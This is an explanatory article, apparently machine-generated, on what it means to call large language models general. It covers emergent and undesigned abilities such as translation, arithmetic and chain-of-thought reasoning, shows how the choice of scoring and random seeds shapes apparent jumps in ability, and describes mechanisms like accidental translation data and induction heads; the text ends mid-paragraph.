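# The Generality of Large Language Models: Abilities Nobody Designed In, and the Gap Between Wide Use and Reliable Performance

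## What does it mean to call a language model general?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They usually then train it to follow instructions. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and people use them to translate, write computer code, edit letters, imitate authors and play characters. Each of these tasks used to need its own program, if software could do it at all. A single model now attempts all of them, which is why people call it general. But the word has at least three meanings, and none of them implies that the model will do a given task correctly.

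### From predicting text to answering requests

An LLM reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A long answer takes thousands of steps, and because of the randomness, the same request can produce different answers.

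Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random. At each position in the training text, an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. These adjustments reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The value of −log *p* is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Researchers call this self-supervision because the correct answers are already in the text and nobody has to label them. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The resulting network is called a "base model".

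A prompt is the text a user gives a model. With a base model, the user tries to write a prompt whose most likely continuation is what they want. In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani give the example of the unfinished sentence "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is", where predicting the next words means translating the phrase. A prompt can also contain worked examples, and a model can learn a task from them without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

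Plain instructions work less well on a base model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) shows how GPT-3 responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible continuation, since the prompt could easily come from a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer. Fortune (2022) described the behaviour as a problem with OpenAI's only commercial product.

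Developers fixed this with post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's paper on the method, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. OpenAI had people compare pairs of outputs, then used their preferences as a reward signal to adjust the model. The resulting model, InstructGPT, answered the moon prompt by starting to explain that people went to the moon. Developers also post-train models on example answers, and on mathematics and coding tasks where a program can check the result.

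This later training has weakened the link between how well a model predicts text and how much it can do. Researchers used to judge models by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss described above. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a paper proposing a new test of machine intelligence, says perplexity was a good proxy in the early days but is no longer fit for the purpose.

### Specified programs and trained models

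A programmer who writes a conventional spellchecker decides beforehand that it will look up each word in a stored list, flag the word if it is absent, and offer the nearest matches. The programmer works from a specification, a statement of the task exact enough to determine whether any output is right. If the checker flags a word that is on the list, it has a bug, and someone can find the line of code responsible. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compares such modular software to a car, whose parts a person can study and replace with predictable effects on the whole.

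The abilities of a new LLM are "discovered, not designed", in a phrase that CSET quotes. Its builders choose a network structure, a body of data and an objective. They do not write in that apples grow on trees or that the verb "bring" needs an object, but trained models pick up both. Training produces billions or trillions of numbers that look random, and the builders learn what the model can do by trying it out.

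That claim is a little too strong for current models. A developer who rewards correct code during post-training intends to make a model that can code. But the developer leaves the method to the training algorithm, and there is no list of the inputs on which the model will succeed.

### Three meanings of "general"

The plainest meaning of "general" is breadth, and European law relies on it. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" however it reaches the market, and can be built into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". The definition includes models "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale" but excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The EU AI Act's *Recital 99* gives large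 generative models as the typical example. The Council of the EU (2026) has since published a regulation amending the Act that leaves this definition unchanged.

The definition of a general-purpose model includes the word "generality" but does not specify how many tasks a model must perform, or how well it must perform them to count as doing so "competently". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines therefore gives a substitute test, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows that some models that meet these criteria may not qualify and that some that don't meet them may, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The law firm Freshfields notes, for example, that a model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images falls outside the definition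 even if its training exceeded the threshold. Developers can look up how much computation a training run used, but they have no comparable measure of a model's breadth.

People also call a model general when it can do tasks it wasn't trained on. Wei and Bommasani give the example of GPT-3 multiplying two-digit numbers, which nobody had explicitly trained it to do. This differs from breadth, because a model could cover a thousand tasks that its developers trained it on and still fail at the next. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, imagine engineers building a sports robot. One assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. Another optimises across the whole range of sports, and that robot manages all three. The example shows the risk of fixing the task list too early, but not that broad training prepares a robot for an unfamiliar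 sport, because the second engineer's range included polo from the start. It is also hard to establish that a task is new to an LLM, because its training text comes from all over the internet. Bengio and colleagues list leaked test questions among the reasons why benchmark scores are weak evidence of real-world performance.

The third meaning is evenness, and it has a mathematical definition. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, start from two imaginary agents that can't be distinguished by their average scores, since both average 0.625 on the same 24 items. One gets the easy items right, but its success rate drops sharply as the items get harder. The other gets some items right and others wrong at every level of difficulty, and it misses every item from one domain.

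This measure of generality starts from a curve, ψ(*h*), which gives the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that an agent solves. The area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*)d*h*, measures capability, or how far up the difficulty scale the agent gets. (This numerical sense is narrower than the word's other meaning, which is whatever a model can do at least some of the time.) Weighting each success by its difficulty gives *M* = ∫*h*ψ(*h*)d*h*, and the spread is defined as *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²). Generality is 1/*S*. If an agent solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it, 2*M* equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Moving successes from easy tasks to hard ones, with the area unchanged, raises *M* and lowers generality.

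Three invented models show the effect on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, with tasks spread evenly along it:

| Invented model | Average score | Capability Ψ | Spread *S* | Generality 1/*S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing above | 50% | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every level | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Fails everything up to 5, solves everything above | 50% | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

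A system can score high on generality and still have low capability. An earlier paper on the idea, *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), compares an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 with one that is perfect up to difficulty 2. They are equally general, but the first is more capable. Real systems can also be highly capable but less general. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs at continuing series of letters, two programs built around arithmetic progressions scored very well on capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed the pattern they were built around but missed simple ones that followed another.

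Dhar and colleagues go further and argue that evenness is the one thing an evaluation must measure, because one system may fail on trivial tasks while another with the same average fails only on the hardest. The argument is sound, but their restatement of the metric does not support it. Their formula for spread measures how widely a model's successes scatter around the mean difficulty of those successes, and it gives exactly the same value for the first and third models in the table.

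In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described LLMs as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks, which would make them fairly general but not very capable. Five years later Bengio and colleagues called the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the systems excel on difficult benchmarks but still fail at some basic tasks. Neither description includes a measured generality score for an LLM. Together they suggest that LLMs have become much more capable, but that their performance across tasks has not become correspondingly more even.

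How uneven a model looks depends on how difficulty is measured. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analyzed 419 flower-classifying programs using two measures of difficulty. Under one measure, the more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32), while under the other the correlation was weakly positive (0.11). People who call an LLM jagged are generally judging difficulty by what humans find hard. *Artificiality's First Exam* also plots performance against difficulty, but takes its difficulty values from a computer search over programs. A model could look more or less even on that scale than on the human one.

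### Capability, reliability and guarantee

Suppose someone gives a model an 800-word letter with twelve misspelled words and asks it to correct the spelling and change nothing else. A correct output fixes those twelve words and leaves the other 788, the punctuation and the layout as they were. This request is closer to a specification than most, but it still leaves some cases undecided. It is unclear whether "colour" is a mistake in a letter to Boston, or whether "there" for "their" is a spelling error or a wrong word. Someone has to decide such cases before anyone can grade the output.

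The model has the *capability* if it returns a correct output at least sometimes under suitable conditions, which may include a carefully worded prompt and several attempts. One perfect letter is enough to prove it. A string of failures is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because another prompt might have worked. CSET notes that evaluations in general can usually show that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

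*Reliability* is how consistently the model does the job across repeated runs, rewordings of the request ("fix the typos, leave the rest") and the ordinary variety of letters. A letter with every typo fixed but one adjective changed counts as a failure, and many senders would never notice the change. This standard is hard to meet because the model can go wrong on any of a letter's 800 words. If it handles each word correctly 99.9% of the time, and slips occur independently, the whole letter comes back right only 45% of the time. To get 99 letters in 100 right, it would have to make no more than about one slip in 80,000 words. Real slips probably cluster, so these numbers give only a rough sense of scale.

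The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability as consistently performing an intended function under the conditions for which a system was designed. The EU AI Act similarly defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Both definitions fit a spellchecker easily because it was designed for a specific task. They are harder to apply to an LLM, which may be asked to write a letter that no designer had in mind. Someone must specify the task and the conditions before the LLM's reliability can be measured, and the result may be quite different for the next task.

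A *guarantee* is a justified claim that failures on a specified task will not exceed a stated rate under stated conditions. For the letter, the claim might be that the model will fail on at most one in a thousand English business letters of up to 800 words, with this version of the model, this prompt and these settings. If the justification rests on tests alone, the tester needs about 3,000 randomly chosen letters in a row without a failure to support that rate at 95% confidence. The evidence no longer applies once the developer changes the model or people start sending a different sort of letter.

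It is easier to trust the model with less. An ordinary program can compare the returned letter with the original and reject every change except those that replace a word missing from the dictionary with one that is in it. If the check works, the sender knows that the model has not changed any word that was already in the dictionary. The sender still does not know whether the model found all twelve mistakes or chose the right replacements, and the check would reject a correct change from "there" to "their" because "there" is also in the dictionary.

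## Which abilities appeared without being designed in, and could they have been foreseen?

In 2018, developers normally built a system to summarise news by training it on many stories paired with human-written summaries, and a translation system needed a different dataset. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained only to predict the next token of web pages, but which could summarise and translate a little. Researchers have since found many more abilities that nobody designed in. They disagree about how far anyone could have predicted these abilities, and part of the disagreement is about how to score the models' answers.

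### Summaries, translations and sums

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and learned from 8 million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had voted up. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues made it summarise by adding "TL;DR:" after a news article. The phrase is short for "too long; didn't read", and people online often write it before a summary. They kept the first three sentences that the model produced as the summary.

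The summaries were poor. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Three random sentences from the article scored 21.0, and its first three sentences scored 31.6. The model also confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. But its score fell to 15.0 without "TL;DR:", so adding those six characters did move the model towards summarizing.

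To test translation, the researchers gave GPT-2 a prompt of English sentences joined to their French equivalents by equals signs, with the last pair left for it to complete. They scored the results with BLEU, which rates a translation's overlap with human versions on a scale up to 100. GPT-2 got 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it got 11.5, about a third of the score of the best system trained without translated sentence pairs. Even these scores surprised the researchers, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training text. They found that about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40 gigabytes of text.

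OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was trained on the same objective and had more than a hundred times as many weights. With 64 example translations in the prompt, it scored 39.2 from French into English and 32.6 from English into French, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). This time, about 7% of the words in the training data were not in English.

GPT-3 could also do arithmetic. OpenAI's researchers wrote 2,000 random problems of each type and put a few solved ones in the prompt. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions, about 25% of four-digit ones and about 10% of five-digit ones. The researchers checked whether it had memorised the answers by searching the training data for the three-digit problems, and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered only two ways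 of writing a problem, so it would have missed others, such as a column of figures in a table. The model's mistakes are better evidence against memorisation, because it often failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it was following some version of the procedure.

The researchers also made up word puzzles that were unlikely to appear often on the web. In one, they put a random punctuation mark or space between each letter of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 solved 8% of these from an instruction alone and 67% after seeing a hundred examples. But no GPT-3 model of any size could recover a word that was spelled backwards.

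### Abilities that people found later

A developer can release a model before anyone discovers what it can do with a different prompt. The best-known case is step-by-step reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a test question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a solved example that showed only the answer, the model answered 27. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote out its own working and correctly answered 9.

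Eight such examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT models and Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The gain appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical working and did worse than when they answered directly. The researchers also tried having the model write a row of dots in place of the working, which gave it extra tokens to compute with, and having it give the working after the answer. Neither did better than ordinary prompting, so the intermediate steps themselves were helping. Others soon found that the examples were unnecessary. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce the same behaviour.

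Codebreaking is a current example. Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). The letter gave French and allied troop positions in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. The model took six hours, and Church needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period. He gave it a single blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). The model had to transcribe the marks before it could break the code, and different specialists normally do those two jobs.

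Church took his solution to Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. Tomokiyo told AFP that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September, some with OpenAI's model and others with Anthropic's. He expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help solve them.

Some claimed solutions are in doubt. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) noted in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, but the first reader to comment linked to a document labelled a refutation. A wrong key usually turns a long message into nonsense, so the right one is easy to recognise. But this cipher is only two lines long, and a message that short may have more than one plausible reading.

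### Three senses of "not designed in"

Calling an ability undesigned can mean that the training objective did not include it. Nearly everything a base model does is undesigned in this sense, since it is trained only to predict the next token. But this means less than it sounds, because when a passage is followed by its translation, predicting the translation well amounts to translating the passage.

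In a stricter sense, an ability is undesigned if the makers did not deliberately include examples of the task in the training data. GPT-2's French is the strongest case because the makers tried to remove French from the data. Its summarising is less clear-cut. Nobody gave it a set of summaries, but Radford and colleagues wanted text as varied as possible so that it would contain demonstrations of many tasks. An ability that meets both this condition and the looser one is undesigned, whether or not anyone expected it.

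The remaining sense is about surprise. Radford and colleagues were surprised that GPT-2 could translate some French, but not that it could do several tasks. They had speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks from examples in its text because doing so would help it predict the text, and they ran their tests to find out whether it did.

| Ability | Did the makers train for it? | Did they supply data for it? | Did they expect it? |
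|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 summarising after "TL;DR:" | No | Only by seeking varied text | In general terms |
| GPT-2 translating from French | No | No, they removed most French | No |
| GPT-3 translating | No | They left other languages in | Yes, after GPT-2 |
| GPT-3 adding three-digit numbers | No | No | They tested for it, but smaller models mostly failed |
| PaLM reasoning from worked examples | No | No | Earlier models gave some reason to try |
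| GPT-6 Astra solving old ciphers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row is uncertain because AFP did not report whether OpenAI had trained the model on ciphers. Specialists saw the possibility, since some were already building AI systems for codebreaking when general-purpose models overtook them. Schneier attributed the result to models being good at work that involves a lot of searching and testing, and developers do train models on mathematics and code, where that approach helps. Church similarly said that AI mostly brings persistence. Codebreaking may therefore be an unplanned use of skills that developers trained on purpose.

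Most of the older examples no longer count as undesigned in current models. Researchers had trained models to write out intermediate steps even before the 2022 prompting result, and developers now do so on a large scale. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes "large reasoning models", which developers train by rewarding success and then allow to search through possible answers. Summarising, which was an experiment with GPT-2, is a product feature of 2026 models. Post-training almost certainly covers it and translation, since both are obvious things to ask an assistant for. Post-training also includes mathematics and coding tasks, so arithmetic and programming are now deliberate targets.

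### Predictable loss and unpredictable skills

An LLM's average prediction loss falls predictably as developers increase its size, data and computation together. The loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by roughly the same factor, and this pattern has held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this regularity makes large training runs a safer investment, but that investors can learn little from it about what the model will be able to do.

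The clearest example from Ganguli and colleagues is GPT-3's three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30% (guessing gives 25%), while the full 280-billion model scored 60%. The group compared predicting a single ability to predicting the weather, which is harder for one day than for a season. Any single task is a tiny part of what a model has learned to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance barely changes.

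*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability: one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' trend. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above it. The researchers catalogued 137 such abilities.

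Whether an ability is emergent in this sense is separate from whether it was designed. GPT-3's ability to translate was not designed in, but it improved smoothly with size. Google researchers deliberately trained models to follow instructions, but the training made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion.

One of the examples shows how wrong an expert forecast can be. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or next-token prediction itself was to blame, and proposed training a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and roughly eight times the computation. The GPT-3 results gave no way to tell whether the task needed a new kind of model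 or just a bigger one.

The graphs make some of these jumps look more sudden than the evidence supports. OpenAI had no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion weights, so nobody knows how accuracy at addition changes across that thirteenfold gap.

### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that emergent abilities might be a "mirage" created by the choice of score. Accuracy and exact match give no credit for a nearly right answer. These scores jump while the probability the model gives each correct token rises smoothly, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument.

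The effect follows from simple multiplication. Suppose a correct answer is *L* tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^*L*:

| Accuracy per token | 1-token answer | 5-token answer | 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

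A series of models whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 to 0.99 is improving steadily. Someone who marks only complete 20-token answers sees a model that can't do the task, then one that sometimes can, then one that usually can. Per-token errors compound over a long answer, which is also why it is hard to correct an 800-word letter without a single mistake.

Applied to GPT-3's addition, the calculation removes much of the drama. If an answer has three digits and errors are independent, whole-answer scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. That is still a large improvement, but the 13-billion model no longer looks like one that can barely add. (Many of the real answers have four digits, and errors in carrying affect neighbouring digits, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

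Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this in their 2022 survey of emergence. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks and found that it was improving even in small models whose scores had not moved. They did not think this settled the matter, because many of the jumps occurred on tasks where the model only has to choose a label or an option, so there is no long answer to get wrong. But multiple-choice scores have a threshold too. If a model raises its probability for the right option from 5% to 30% but still gives another option 40%, its score does not change.

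Scoring therefore explains why a skill can seem to come from nowhere, and developers can address this by tracking the probability of the right answer as well as the number of right answers. The jump is still real for users. Someone adding up an invoice can't use a total with 93% of its digits right, so for them the ability does arrive late and quickly. Scoring also doesn't explain every case. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, still showed a breakthrough under smoother scores.

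### The same model, a different random seed

Graphs of ability against size usually show one model at each size. Each training run starts from random weights and goes through its data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked what happens when only the seed changes.

Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that mostly failed, though all had the same design and data. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A graph with one model per size will tend to show that abrupt switch. On a counting task, one choice of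 seed produced a sudden jump with size and another produced almost a straight line.

Scoring does not easily explain this. Zhao and colleagues also measured each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change, and the two groups remained. Only some models had learned a method that works for longer numbers. The researchers also found that models needed a minimum size to succeed, but it was smaller than the size at which most did. A developer who trained one model at each size could easily conclude that the task needs a much larger model than it does.

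The evidence from actual language models is thinner. Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two small Qwen2.5 models, randomised their final layers 80 times and retrained them on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. The versions with half a billion weights split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or more. Those with 1.5 billion all scored around 25% or better. Guessing gives 25%, so the two groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned to reply with a valid option, which is a modest ability.

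*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap with models that went through complete pretraining. It uses the Pythia family, which has ten versions with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. On a test of repeating a sequence from the prompt, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models at 160 million and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied by seed. The researchers trace the sudden improvement to the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to.

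Some of these models are thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, and the rest are not much more than a hundredth of its size, so they can't show how much luck affects a current frontier model. But they suggest that if the chance of success rises with size, large models should learn easy skills whatever the seed. Luck should then matter most for the hardest skills that a model of a given size can learn, which are also the skills developers most want to forecast.

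### Forecasting a score before training the model

Berti and colleagues review several ways to make such forecasts. One first predicts loss from computation, then predicts the task score from loss. Another, called PASSUNTIL, repeatedly samples a small model's answers until one passes, so that researchers can measure success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero. This addresses the problem of all-or-nothing scores, because a rise from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in 1,000 is a trend researchers can extrapolate. A third approach uses easier tasks as proxies for the difficult one.

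Zhao and colleagues report that Snell and colleagues (2024) trained models specifically on a task that normally only larger models can do, and the ability then appeared in some smaller ones. This suggests that the smaller models had the capacity for the skill but had seen too few examples of it. The method also gives developers an early warning, since if a small model can learn a task with a little extra training, a larger model may learn it without any.

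Each method depends on a relationship that may not hold. Berti and colleagues conclude that pretraining loss predicts task performance, but that this relationship can fail completely when the test material differs from the training data. They also describe tasks where, as models grow, scores on easy questions can rise and then dip while scores on hard ones dip and then rise. The average score stays flat until both are rising, so a forecaster who saw only the average would expect no progress.

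Even a good forecast of loss can produce a poor forecast of success. In the 20-token example, a developer who predicts 0.97 accuracy per token and gets 0.95 is off by two percentage points, but the predicted success rate is 54% and the actual rate is 36%. Results also vary randomly between seeds, so when a skill appears in some training runs but not others, the forecast should be the probability that it will appear.

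Forecasts of general improvement have been much more accurate. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) predicted that GPT-2's scores on summarising, translation and similar tasks would rise with more computation and data, on the grounds that these tasks are part of predicting language. A year later, GPT-3 scored higher on translation, as predicted.

But anyone forecasting a score has to choose a task first, and people can use a general model for tasks that no forecaster chose. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game whose developers had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play. Players found that they could get it to discuss any subject with the right inputs. The researchers also tried language models as recommendation systems, a rare use for them, and were surprised that larger models did increasingly well with almost no preparation. OpenAI's 2019 announcement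 listed the beneficial uses the company could anticipate, including writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition, but it did not mention programming. By 2022, Ganguli and colleagues could cite a Google model whose attempts at programming problems were correct 13% of the time, up from 6% for a model half its size.

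## Why does learning to predict text produce abilities nobody asked for?

Many web pages show people doing tasks. A phrasebook gives a sentence and then its French translation, a forum user describes a bug and someone replies with corrected code, and a worked exercise ends with an answer. To predict the translation, the corrected code or the answer well, a model has to translate, debug or calculate, so training favours these abilities whether or not a developer had them in mind.

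Researchers can test how much of an ability comes from such passages by removing them from the training data and training again. They have done this most directly for translation.

### Thirty million accidental translations

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched the training data of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, for translations that nobody had put there on purpose. The data contained 780 billion tokens, half of them from social media conversations. Software labelled the language of each token and identified 1.4% of the passages as containing stretches of both English and another language. The researchers read 100 of the English and French passages. In 55, the mix of languages had nothing to do with translation, because people had switched languages mid-conversation, cited a foreign title, or posted unrelated text on the same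 web page. Twenty contained translations, 20 contained looser equivalents such as a summary in the other language, and the software had mislabelled the other 5.

The researchers then looked for translated sentences automatically. They converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and paired sentences across the two languages whose numbers were close. Only 0.34% of passages contained a pair, but that came to more than 30 million pairs in 44 languages, with thousands for even the rarest language. A conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French pairs scored 37.3 on BLEU, nearly as high as the 38.1 scored by one trained on about as many pairs from a standard translation dataset.

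None of this proved that PaLM had learned from the pairs. To find out, the researchers trained smaller versions of it and removed one kind of text after another, each time substituting other text so that the total stayed the same. These are the average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt:

| Training text | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
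|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translation pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Also without other bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The passages with translation pairs made up 0.5% of the mixture. Removing them lowered the smaller model's score by 7.4 points, more than half, and the larger model's by only 1.8. The training data therefore contained examples of translation, even though nobody intended to teach it. But the larger model could still translate after training on English alone, if the other language used the Latin alphabet. Some foreign text had probably slipped past the filters, and related languages share many words, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. Briakou and colleagues did not retrain the 540-billion-parameter model, so nobody knows how much its translation depends on the pairs.

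A later experiment narrows down which bilingual text matters. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing all bilingual text from the training data cut the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only documents that set sentences beside their translations raised the score to 20.2, while restoring only text in which people switch between languages raised it to just 12.4, although there was several times more of it. Part of the problem was that the model without bilingual text, when asked to translate into German, produced German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything.

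The full PaLM had a milder form of the same problem. It wrote in the requested language 69% of the time when the prompt labelled the languages in English, such as "French:". Briakou and colleagues noticed that the accidental translations often used labels like "Français:" instead. When they used such labels in the prompt, the figure rose to 97%. The model already had the ability, but the usual prompt often failed to bring it out.

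Developers have since begun to include such text in training on purpose. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) describes training on bilingual text in more than 500 languages.

### Working out which task is under way

Translations in the training data explain how a model can translate, but not why a prompt containing a few English sentences with their French translations makes it translate the next one. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes that the model infers what kind of document it is reading. Pretraining already requires this inference, because a document's subject and format affect which words appear in it. A prompt made of examples is an unusual document, but the examples are still evidence that another translation comes next.

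Suppose the probability that a text is a translation exercise is 1% before any examples appear, and each example is 20 times more likely in a translation exercise than in the alternative. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by 20. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become 20 to 99 after one example (a probability of about 17%), 400 to 99 after two (about 80%) and 8,000 to 99 after three (about 99%). A much rarer task needs only a few more examples. One that starts at one in a million reaches 76% after five. But a task that starts at a probability of zero stays at zero, however many examples the user supplies.

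The model doesn't carry out this sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the inference "amortized", which means that training does the heavy computation once and the finished network then approximates the answer. The approximation is visible in the results. The order of the examples makes no difference to the sum, but it did matter when Xie and Liang trained small models on artificial documents, as it does for large LLMs. In some cases, the small models did better with no examples at all.

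*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides the remaining error into uncertainty about the task, which shrinks as the prompt grows, and the gap between the model and an ideal Bayesian predictor. Because of that gap, someone who gives several clear examples can remove nearly all doubt about what they want and still get a wrong answer.

### A circuit that continues patterns

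Researchers have also found some of the mechanisms behind in-context learning. LLMs are generally transformers, networks whose layers contain components called attention heads. An attention head lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens, and its attention pattern is how heavily it weights each of them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pair of heads that together find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it.

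Suppose a story introduces a character called Vorlin Taske and mentions "Vorlin" again two pages later, and suppose each name is a single token. In an early layer, a head at "Taske" records that the previous token was "Vorlin". In a later layer, the induction head, working at the second "Vorlin", uses this record to locate "Taske" and makes it more probable as the next token. The circuit needs two layers because nothing connects "Taske" with the second "Vorlin" until the first head has made its record. It also works for names that never occurred in the training data, so it can't depend on having memorized them.

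The 2022 paper argues that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, well beyond copying names. The original evidence came from very small models with one to three layers. The heads formed at the same time as these models got better at using earlier text, and removing the heads made the models worse at it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival candidate, "function vector" heads, whose output is a compact representation of the task.

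Models also copy text in more than one way. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some heads copy token by token, while others copy whole words by meaning. The word-level heads do word-level translation, and the token-level heads are essential for copying nonsense strings. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have reproduced exactly. A model editing a letter needs exact copying for every word it should leave unchanged.

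Ordinary text contains few lists of solved examples, so it is less obvious where the training for all this comes from. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* that it comes from phrases in the same document that follow a similar template. In one example, a medical text mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, they trained a model slightly on one phrase and checked whether it got better at predicting the other. They then replaced the last token of the second phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text.

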